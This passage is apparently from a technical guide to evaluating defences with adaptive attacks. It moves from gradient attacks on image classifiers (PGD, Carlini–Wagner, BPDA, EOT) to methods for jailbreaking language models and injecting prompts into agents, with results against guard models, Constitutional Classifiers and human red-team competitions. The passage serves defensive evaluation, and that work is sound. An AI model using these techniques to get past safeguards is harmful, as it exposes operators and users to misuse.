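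PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, so testers usually repeat it from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. That seems reasonable for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks they studied, but their results are little evidence about a defence that makes the gradients useless.

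### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD limits the size of the change and searches within that limit for the highest loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an attack that instead starts with a particular wrong label t and searches for the smallest change δ that makes the model output it. In the two-pixel example, the smallest change that works is about 0.088 on each pixel, so an attack can succeed with a limit of 0.10 but not with a limit of 0.08.

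A computer cannot easily search under the condition "the label must be t", so Carlini and Wagner turn the condition into a penalty. The attacker minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f measures how far the model is from giving label t:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

Here Z(x′)_i is the logit for label i. With κ set to 0, the penalty reaches zero when the logit for t equals the highest of the others, and after that the attack mainly reduces the size of the change. A higher κ makes the attack continue until the logit for the wrong label, t, exceeds the others by a margin.

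The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find a good value by binary search, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each in their experiments. They write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which keeps it between 0 and 1, and search over w.

They also compared seven versions of f. The best version produced changes about a third as large as those from the worst, cross-entropy, which was the usual choice at the time. Their attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

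PGD is usually the better choice for testing a claim such as "50% accuracy at a limit of 8/255". In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain that PGD can enforce the limit exactly because the permitted images form a simple region, whereas the penalty method depends on tuning c and is not guaranteed to work on neural networks. The Carlini–Wagner attack is more useful when there is no agreed limit, or when the tester wants to know how much harder a defence makes an attack.

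### Repairing unusable gradients

Both attacks need a gradient that points somewhere useful. Athalye and colleagues developed or adapted three repairs for defences that do not provide one.

#### Substituting a smooth function (BPDA)

A computer finds a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the model to get the output, and the backward pass multiplies the slopes of all the steps, from the output back to the pixels. If any step has a slope of zero, the whole product is zero.

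A defence might round each pixel value to the nearest quarter before classifying the image. Rounding is flat between its jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and an attacker who computes the gradient gets zero for every pixel. The classifier may still be as vulnerable as it was without the rounding.

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, keeps the real step on the forward pass and replaces it on the backward pass with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Write p for the defence's step, f for the classifier and g for the smooth substitute. For a single pixel, the true slope and its replacement are

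true: p′(x) · f′(p(x))
BPDA: g′(x) · f′(p(x))

When p returns something close to its input, the simplest substitute is g(x) = x, whose slope is 1. The attacker then computes the classifier's slope at the processed image and applies the resulting step to the original image. In the rounding example, a pixel of 0.40 becomes 0.50, so the attacker uses the classifier's slope at 0.50. If that slope shows that lowering the pixel would help the attack, the attacker lowers it from 0.40. A change of 0.031 is enough to take it below 0.375, where the defence rounds it to 0.25 instead of 0.50.

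Athalye and colleagues used this substitute against defences that compress images or reduce the number of colour levels. They needed a different substitute for thermometer encoding, which turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000 when it uses ten levels. They replaced each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp.

The attack should use the substitute only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding, presumably because the attacker is then fooling a model different from the real one. BPDA tends to need more steps because each gradient is slightly wrong.

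Tramèr and colleagues regard BPDA as a last resort, because it works only if some smooth function resembles the step it replaces. The "Weakness into a Strength" detector, for instance, uses two checks, one of which counts how many steps an attack needs to change an image's label and rejects the image if the number is too high. Its developers tested it with a loss that had four terms, two of which needed BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example that the classifier was very confident about, then searched, without gradients, along the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

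#### Averaging over randomness (EOT)

If a defence makes random choices, the gradient can differ each time the attacker computes it. Suppose a defence transforms each image in one of two equally likely ways, and the gradient for some pixel is +3 under one and −1 under the other. The average is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so an attacker who computes one gradient per step will raise the pixel about half the time and lower it the other half, with no net change on average.

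The remedy is to average before taking the sign. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which used it to make adversarial examples that still worked after changes of angle and viewpoint. For a classifier f_r whose output depends on random choices r, the attacker uses

∇ E[ f_r(x) ] = E[ ∇f_r(x) ] ≈ (1/n) · ( ∇f_r₁(x) + … + ∇f_rₙ(x) )

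where r₁ to rₙ are separate random draws. The number needed varies. Athalye and colleagues found 10 draws per step enough for stochastic activation pruning, while the attack on ME-Net used 40.

Averaging does little for an attack if it is done at the wrong stage. Mixup inference is a defence that blends each image with randomly chosen others. Its developers tested it by running several separate attacks on an image and averaging the resulting adversarial examples. Each attack followed an unreliable gradient, so the average was not much better. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blended images at every step of the attack, which removed nearly all of the robustness that the blending had seemed to add.

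#### Searching over different variables (reparameterisation)

Some defences clean an image by running an optimisation that may take hundreds of steps. Passing a gradient back through all those steps multiplies many slopes together, so the gradient either shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

Reparameterisation avoids the loop. Let g be the cleaning step. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the cleaning leaves alone, so that

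g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attacker then writes the image as x = h(z) and searches over z. The cleaning has no effect on such images, so the attacker can use the gradient of f(h(z)) without differentiating the cleaning loop.

Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce, so the generative model itself can serve as h. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the model could produce. A perfect version of the defence would have left these unchanged, but the real version finds the nearest image only approximately, and the small errors made the attack fail. So the researchers used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of images.

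#### Choosing a repair

The table lists the repair for each symptom. A defence can show several symptoms at once, so an attack may need more than one repair. The attack on ME-Net, for example, needed both BPDA and EOT.

| What the tester sees | Usual cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or missing gradients, although larger changes to the image do alter the output | A step that jumps, such as rounding | BPDA |
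| Infinite values or numerical errors | Unstable arithmetic in the code | Remove or rewrite the unstable operations |
| A different gradient each time for the same image | Random choices in the defence | EOT |
| Gradients that vanish or explode on the way back through a long loop | A defence that runs its own optimisation | Reparameterisation, or BPDA for the whole loop |
| Tiny gradients on images the model is almost certain about | Very large gaps between logits | A loss that uses the logits directly |
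| A gradient that changes completely after a minute change to the image | Many small jumps in the model's output | Estimating the slope over a wider area |

Before using any of these, the tester should check that the gradient is unusable. The faulty line of code in Sabre's evaluation applied BPDA to a step that did not need it.

### Deciding what to attack

Tramèr and colleagues summarise their experience in seven themes, of which the main one is simplicity. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the papers that proposed the defences. The researchers started as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added something only when that failed. A simple attack can fail for fewer reasons than one with four loss terms and two approximations, so when it fails, the tester can check each possible reason.

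If the attacker can compute a gradient through the whole defence, it is usually simplest to attack it as a single system. One of the thirteen, the robust sparse Fourier transform, is meant to stop attackers who alter only a few pixels. It compresses each image, rebuilds it and classifies the result. Its developers had tested it on adversarial examples made for the classifier without the compression. Tramèr and colleagues easily rewrote the compression so that a standard library could differentiate it, then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for few-pixel changes on the complete system. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

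More complicated defences often depend on one or two parts, which an attacker can target. One generative classifier in the study uses three networks and adds up four terms to score each class. Attacks on the combined score had failed even with very large changes to the input. Tramèr and colleagues found that three of the terms hardly differed between classes, so they attacked the fourth. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The classifier's detector, which rejects unusual outputs, caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

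### Choosing the loss

Maximising the obvious loss for a classifier, which measures how wrong its answer is, can make an attack easier to detect. A detector called "The Odds are Odd" adds noise to an image and checks whether the logits shift more than they would for an ordinary image. It can recognise the images PGD produces, which the model tends to be unusually confident about. It can also recognise images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, because they are so close to the boundary between two labels that noise often restores the original label.

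Tramèr and colleagues therefore aimed for an image that looked ordinary to the model. They picked an unaltered image from another class and changed the attacked image until its logits matched, by minimising

‖ Z(x′) − Z(x_other) ‖²

The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images. When the attack also averaged over the noise with expectation over transformation (EOT), the detector caught none. The defence's developers had used EOT too, but with the usual loss, and it had not helped them much.

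Another useful change is to target one wrong label at a time and keep the best result. This takes longer than looking for any mistake, but it is often easier to write a loss for "classify this as a cat" than for "classify this as anything except a dog".

#### When a higher loss is not a better attack

A loss is consistent if raising it always brings the attack closer to success. If the loss is inconsistent, an attack can maximise it and still fail.

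For example, one version of the defence called asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class a detector that scores the image. The system labels the image with the highest-scoring class, but rejects the image if that score is too low. The developers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. The following invented numbers show what can go wrong. The true class is dog, the system rejects scores below 2, and the attacker's limit allows two changes to the image.

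| Image | Dog | Cat | Bird | Highest wrong score | Highest wrong score minus dog score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 | Dog |
| Change A | 9 | 7 | 2 | 7 | −2 | Dog |
| Change B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Cat |

The developers' loss is the highest wrong score, which is 7 for change A and 4 for change B. A perfect optimiser would choose A, but A also raises the dog score, so the system would still answer "dog". Change B has a lower loss but makes the system answer "cat" with a score above the threshold. More steps or more random starts would not help, since the optimiser has already found the maximum.

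Subtracting the score of the true class solves the problem here, because the difference is positive only when a wrong class scores higher. Tramèr and colleagues used a version of this for each wrong label in turn. Once that label was ahead by a small margin, they raised its score further so that the system would not reject the image. This attack reduced accuracy to 37%. They think accuracy would not fall much further, because the defence is simple and because doubling the number of steps or using ten random starts lowered it by only about one more percentage point.

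Bryniarski and colleagues show that adding the losses for a classifier and a detector can cause a similar problem, because the attack may use its allowed perturbation on a detector it has already fooled.

An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used an inconsistent loss against EMPIR, in which three models vote, because it was quick to write, and it reduced accuracy to 1.5%. A successful attack needs no further justification, so consistency matters most when an attack fails and the tester wants to know whether the defence caused the failure.

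### A full case: k-Winners-Take-All

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposes a defence that destroys gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, whereas a layer in an ordinary network keeps all its positive values and sets the negative ones to zero. In the strongest version of the defence, k is a tenth of the number of values in the layer.

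Suppose k is 2 and a layer has the values 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10. The layer passes on only the two largest, 0.90 and 0.80. If a tiny change to the image swaps the second and third values, the layer passes on the first and third instead, and the next layer receives a very different input. The difference grows from layer to layer, so the slightest change to the image makes the output jump.

Xiao and colleagues anticipated BPDA. They knew of no smooth function that could approximate their layers, and argued that even if one existed, its errors would build up across the network until the gradient was useless. They tested the defence on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.031, using several gradient attacks and adversarial examples transferred from other models. A network with the defence kept 13.1% accuracy after ordinary training and 50.7% after adversarial training, compared with 43.6%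 for an adversarially trained standard network.

They also checked whether black-box attacks succeeded more often than white-box ones, a known warning sign of gradient masking, and found that they did not. However, Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the only black-box attacks in the original tests were transfers from other models, which are often weak. Even the best typically succeed less than half the time. The tests had left out black-box attacks that query the defended model itself. The gradient attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps without repeats, and some were designed to keep the overall change small (ℓ2), although the claim concerned the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞).

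The first experiment ran PGD for 400 steps, but the extra steps did not solve the problem. The loss jumped up and down without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck.

They then plotted the model's output along a random direction from an image. Even for changes of at most 0.1%, the output was a series of plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The attack had failed because the gradient correctly described the plateau the image was on but not the next one, and a normal PGD step crosses many plateaus.

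That suggested a new hypothesis. If the plateaus rise on the whole in some direction, an attacker could find that direction by looking at a wider area. Tramèr and colleagues took 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each step, about as large as the permitted change, and used them to estimate the overall slope. They arranged the perturbations in pairs, adding each one to the image and subtracting it. A standard estimate of this kind is

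slope ≈ (1 / Mσ²) · Σ [ L(x + δ) − L(x − δ) ] · δ

where M is the number of perturbed images, σ is the typical size of a perturbation, and the sum runs over the M/2 pairs.

In the conference version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues say that they used differences in the loss, as in this formula, but the formula in the longer version averages gradients. Differences make more sense for this defence. Every tread of a staircase is flat, so the average slope of the treads is zero however steep the stairs are, but comparing the heights of two treads shows which way is up.

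With this estimate in place of the gradient, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack takes a lot of computation, with about two million perturbed images for each image attacked, but it is simple. Xiao and colleagues may have been right that nobody could find the smooth substitute for their layers that BPDA requires, but the attacker only needed to smooth the loss of the whole model.

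The ensemble diversity case also shows why it helps to try different optimisers. Many of the original attacks followed the same kind of gradient, so they failed for the same reason. The attack that finally brought accuracy to 0% instead started from a badly distorted image that the model already misclassified, and moved along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image.

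### Strong attacks inside adversarial training

The 0.16% result is far worse than the roughly 40% accuracy that the same kind of network reaches with adversarial training alone. If a defence stops the attack used in training from finding strong adversarial examples, the model trains on weak ones and never learns to handle strong ones.

The same thing happened with thermometer encoding. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, generated the training examples with their own attack, and reported 80% accuracy against it. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, but BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. A developer who wants to combine a new defence with adversarial training therefore needs a strong adaptive attack before training begins, and should compare the result with adversarial training alone.

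## Building attacks on language-model defences

Nearly all strong attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient or an estimate of one. Researchers first tried the same approach on language models, where it works much worse. The strongest attacks on language models now come from people or from other language models that write and revise text.

### Why image methods carry over badly

A pixel can change by a tiny amount, and a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change accurately. Text doesn't allow tiny changes. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss L at a token's embedding e, then estimate what would happen if a different token, with embedding e′, took its place:

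L(e′) ≈ L(e) + ∇L(e) · (e′ − e)

The estimate is reliable only when e′ is close to e, but the embeddings of two different tokens are usually far apart. Nasr and colleagues add that a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably.

The best-known gradient attack on language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model to test which ones help. It usually runs for 500 steps of 512 queries each, which is 256,000 queries to write 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 strings of that length, so even this search covers almost none of them. GCG also needs the model's weights. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, cite recent evidence that such methods are less effective on larger and newer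 models.

A jailbreak can also be any text, so the search space is far larger than it is for an image. Rando and colleagues note that many successful jailbreaks use role-play, long conversations or social engineering. An optimiser that swaps one token at a time is unlikely to find these and usually produces gibberish.

The attacker also needs a number that rises as the attack gets closer to success, but nobody has a formula for "a harmful answer". A common substitute is the probability that the model outputs some fixed phrase. Nasr and colleagues used such a score against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, and their automated attacker learned to repeat the target word many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the score went up, but the increase was not evidence about the defence. This is the same fault as an inconsistent loss in an attack on an image classifier. The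 team checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe attacks on language models as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next candidates. Four families of attack fit this description.

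| Attacker | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Swap in tokens that the gradient favours | The loss, such as the probability of a target phrase | The swaps that help most | Continue from the edited text |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model writes a candidate | A reward based on the system's response | Attempts with high rewards | Adjust the attacking model's weights to make such attempts more likely |
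| Evolutionary search | A language model rewrites earlier candidates | Written feedback and a mark out of 10 | A pool of strong and varied candidates | Show the writing model a new sample from the pool |
| People | Write or edit a text | Watch what the system does | The attempts that came closest | Revise the approach |

In the team's reinforcement learning attack, the attacking model had five tries per session and received the system's response and its own score after each. It ran 32 sessions per target, and training then reinforced the most successful ones. The researchers gave the model the methods section of the paper describing each defence. In the evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight candidate attacks at a time, with up to 800 queries per target.

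Scoring is the hardest step to get right. An attacker that learns only whether each attempt succeeded can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so it is effectively guessing until its first success. An image attacker has the same difficulty when its gradient is zero everywhere. The evolutionary search avoided the problem by using a critic, a second language model that read the system's output and scored each attempt. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) addressed the same problem in reinforcement learning, where an attacker that almost always fails has little to learn from. They changed the training to keep the attacker exploring and to give its rare successes more weight. Across 13 benchmarks, they found that current defences against prompt injection were still vulnerable.

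Much of the work of adapting an attack to a particular defence also goes into designing the score. Against guard models, Nasr and colleagues fed the guard's verdict and confidence back to the search. Against Data Sentinel, a defence in which a second model checks each input, they rewarded the attacker for passing the check as well as for redirecting the main model.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues (October 2025) chose twelve defences that use a wide range of techniques, and attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to work.

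Three of the twelve defences rely on prompts. Spotlighting marks the untrusted material so the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material so the model does not lose track of it. The team tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. AgentDojo's own static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds an optimised prompt meant to stop jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack defeated it on 98% of targets, and the gradient attack on 96%.

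Another three defences train the model on known or generated attacks. The developers of MetaSecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search reached 96%. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Nasr and colleagues compare these defences with early adversarial training for image models, which failed when developers used weak or precomputed attacks. Adversarial training worked when developers generated new attacks against the model throughout its training.

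Four of the defences are guard models that detect injected instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary notes, so a guard strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

The last two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel tells a second model to repeat a hidden key and ignore the input, and raises an alarm if the key is missing from the output. The attacker evaded this check and made the main model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence. The search also usually beat MELON, the defence described earlier that compares two runs of the agent, even without information about its design.

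The results differ greatly between the underlying models, which these headline figures don't show. For two of the four models tested, the table gives the attack success rates on AgentDojo and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
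| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The 1% figure for static attacks comes from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini, static attacks succeeded against Spotlighting 28% of the time, almost as often as they did with no defence. On GPT-5 Mini they never succeeded, even with no defence, so a static test on that model could not have shown whether any of the defences worked.

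GPT-5 Mini was also harder for the search to attack, though Nasr and colleagues predict that a larger budget would produce high success rates there too. Their conclusion that the prompting defences add no robustness fits the Gemini results better than the GPT-5 Mini results, where the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. In a test of 80 scenarios, a drop that large is probably not due to chance. Spotlighting may have made the model more robust, or it may only have made the search less efficient. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

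Others have since found the same gap between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports it for every type of defence tested, and again on a second model.

### People and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote injections one at a time and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place, so they adapted their attacks to what they saw.

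The competition and the evolutionary search shared 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model. People collectively succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. People therefore did better collectively largely because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario, while the search had a single run. The researchers think several independent runs would have helped the search considerably.

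The share of submissions that succeed in a competition is a poor measure of a defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded when there was no defence and 43.7% when Spotlighting was on. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model so much weaker. Competitors earned prizes for the shortest successful attack, so those who found a successful attack had good reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it.

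Larger competitions have broken many more models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which over 62,000 succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

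Successes in that competition rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants do not seem to have been running out of ideas. A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against somebody who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 500 attempts would be

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%

Real attempts are not independent, and some scenarios are much harder than others, so this is only a rough guide.

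The best programs are now at least as good as people at prompt injection, although Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that people were still better attackers than programs. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacking model that OpenAI trained against a varied group of defending models, which were learning at the same time. On scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human competitors. GPT-5.5, without this training, roughly matched the competitors with a single attack per scenario. Few testers could build a similar model, because training GPT-Red took as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

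Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, say that human testing may be close to saturation, since attacks from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But those attacks are static, because they are old attacks reused on new models. For their own attack, the researchers targeted Gemini 4 Argon without its usual external safeguards. They used 16 agents in teams of two, which shared notes and their best candidates and had 320 queries between them.

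The result depended heavily on which model ran the attacking agents. When weaker Gemini models ran them, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios over the first 150 queries. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran them, it resisted in 87 scenarios over the first 150 queries and in 66 over all 320. The planted instructions asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so these figures measure whether the model obeys a third party's instructions. It might refuse more often if the action were plainly harmful.

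### Defences that have held up better

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that learned from its failures tried more than 20,000 times to extract secrets from a model under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This result is encouraging for protecting passwords, because a program can look for a known secret, but less so for blocking harmful answers about chemical weapons, because nobody can list them all in advance.

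Constitutional Classifiers, the guard models developed by the AI company Anthropic, are designed for that harder task. For the first trial, Anthropic invited 405 people, and 183 actively took part. It described the system to them, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and for most of the trial told them which of their answers had passed and let them try again. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine reports contained more than six answers at that level of detail.

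The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a real product. An improved version, built to block chemical-weapons information, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Fewer than 5% of automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded against that version, but the paper did not test it against people trying to break it.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model over seven days. It reported about 3,700 hours of work and 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, so a five-day demonstration would have missed the four participants who did so in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

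Further testing exposed a weakness in the design, which used separate guard models to check the prompt and the reply. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text, or have the model answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single guard that checks the reply in the context of the prompt. Later versions use less compute because a lightweight first check selects which exchanges need closer examination.

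*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four versions of a defence. It defines a serious weakness as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A universal jailbreak gets answers to all eight.

| Version | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
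| One guard that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small guard first, larger guard if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The evidence for ranking the production version first is weak, although it looks the most robust. At the third version's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, so finding only one is unsurprising. Even at the first version's rate, which would produce an average of 3.7, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The production version also faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, less than half as many as the public demonstration. The zero in the third row covers only the bounty programme. Experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

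The fall in refusals is much better established. Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate on a month of real traffic, and it is far below the prototype's 44%. A guard model can evidently resist skilled attackers for a long time without making a chatbot useless.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack whose only feedback is whether the guard blocked each input. The attack produced a universal jailbreak for Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries, at a cost of roughly $330. Anthropic confirmed that this jailbreak would have met its bounty programme's standard.

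### How large a budget is fair

Whether that attack refutes the defence depends on what the defence is claimed to stop. According to UK AISI, Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. UK AISI also tried it on OpenAI's guard for GPT-5, using accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary account that set off the guard so often would probably have lost access.

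Competitions can give attackers other advantages. Participants in the study by Dziemian and colleagues saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, which an outsider would normally have to find out. In Anthropic's demonstration, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real criminal would have to follow the instructions in the answer to find out whether they worked.

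These objections to reading a success rate as a forecast of real attacks are reasonable, but they give little reason to trust most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The search was allowed 800 queries per scenario. When it succeeded, the median number it needed ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model, which is few enough for an ordinary user to send in an afternoon.

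A limited attack budget is also harder to justify when attackers can share their work. One person may spend months on a universal jailbreak that others can then copy with little effort. Next year's attacking models may also succeed within a budget that is too small for today's, as the results with stronger and weaker Gemini attackers suggest.

Giving the attacker an unlimited budget can hide progress. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, although testers still broke every system. An evaluation that recorded only whether a system was broken would have given the same result at both dates. Evaluators learn more by giving the attacker a large budget and reporting the success rate at several points within it, as Kurakin and colleagues do at 150 and 320 queries.

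If an operator relies on bans to keep attackers' budgets small, the bans are part of the defence and the test should include them. Testers should use accounts that the operator can close, and be free to open new ones, as a real attacker would.

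## Running all strong attacks and scoring the worst case for each input

An attacker who fails with one method can try another, and needs only one to work. A tester should therefore run every strong attack on every input, and count an input as safe only if all of them fail. This is called the per-input worst case.

Let s_a(x) be 1 if the model still classifies input x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it does not. For n inputs and a set of attacks A, the measured robust accuracy is

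R_A = (1/n) · Σ_i [ min over a in A of s_a(x_i) ]

A weaker method is to calculate accuracy under each attack separately and report the lowest figure:

min over a in A of [ (1/n) · Σ_i s_a(x_i) ]

The average of the per-input minimums can never be higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack. For any attack b in the set, the minimum over all attacks on input x_i is at most s_b(x_i), so the average of the minimums is at most the accuracy under b. This includes the case where b is the strongest attack.

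The difference can be large. In this invented example, a cross marks an input that the attack fooled.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Attack C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| All three | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 20% |

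The three separate figures are not enough to calculate the 20%. If all three attacks had fooled the same four inputs, the worst-case score would be 60%, and if they had fooled all ten between them, it would be 0%.

The tester can save time by running each attack only on the inputs that survived the earlier ones. Here that takes 20 runs (10, then 6, then 4) instead of 30, and gives the same result. But it makes the later attacks look weaker than they are. Attack B breaks two more inputs if it runs second and none if it runs last, although it is as strong as the others on its own.

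The same rule applies to language models, where the inputs are forbidden requests or attack scenarios. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, for example, no single participant who tried every scenario broke them all, but the participants together broke every one.

Scoring the worst case for each input magnifies mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 1% of failed jailbreaks as successes, and the tester tries 50 jailbreaks on each request. If the errors are independent, about 40% of the requests that withstood all 50 will count as broken. The tester should therefore recheck each recorded success and, for images, also check that the change stayed within the allowed limit.

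### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard set of attacks for image classifiers, called AutoAttack, which scores the worst case for each input. They thought many evaluations had failed because researchers chose bad settings or used attacks that were too similar. AutoAttack has four components:

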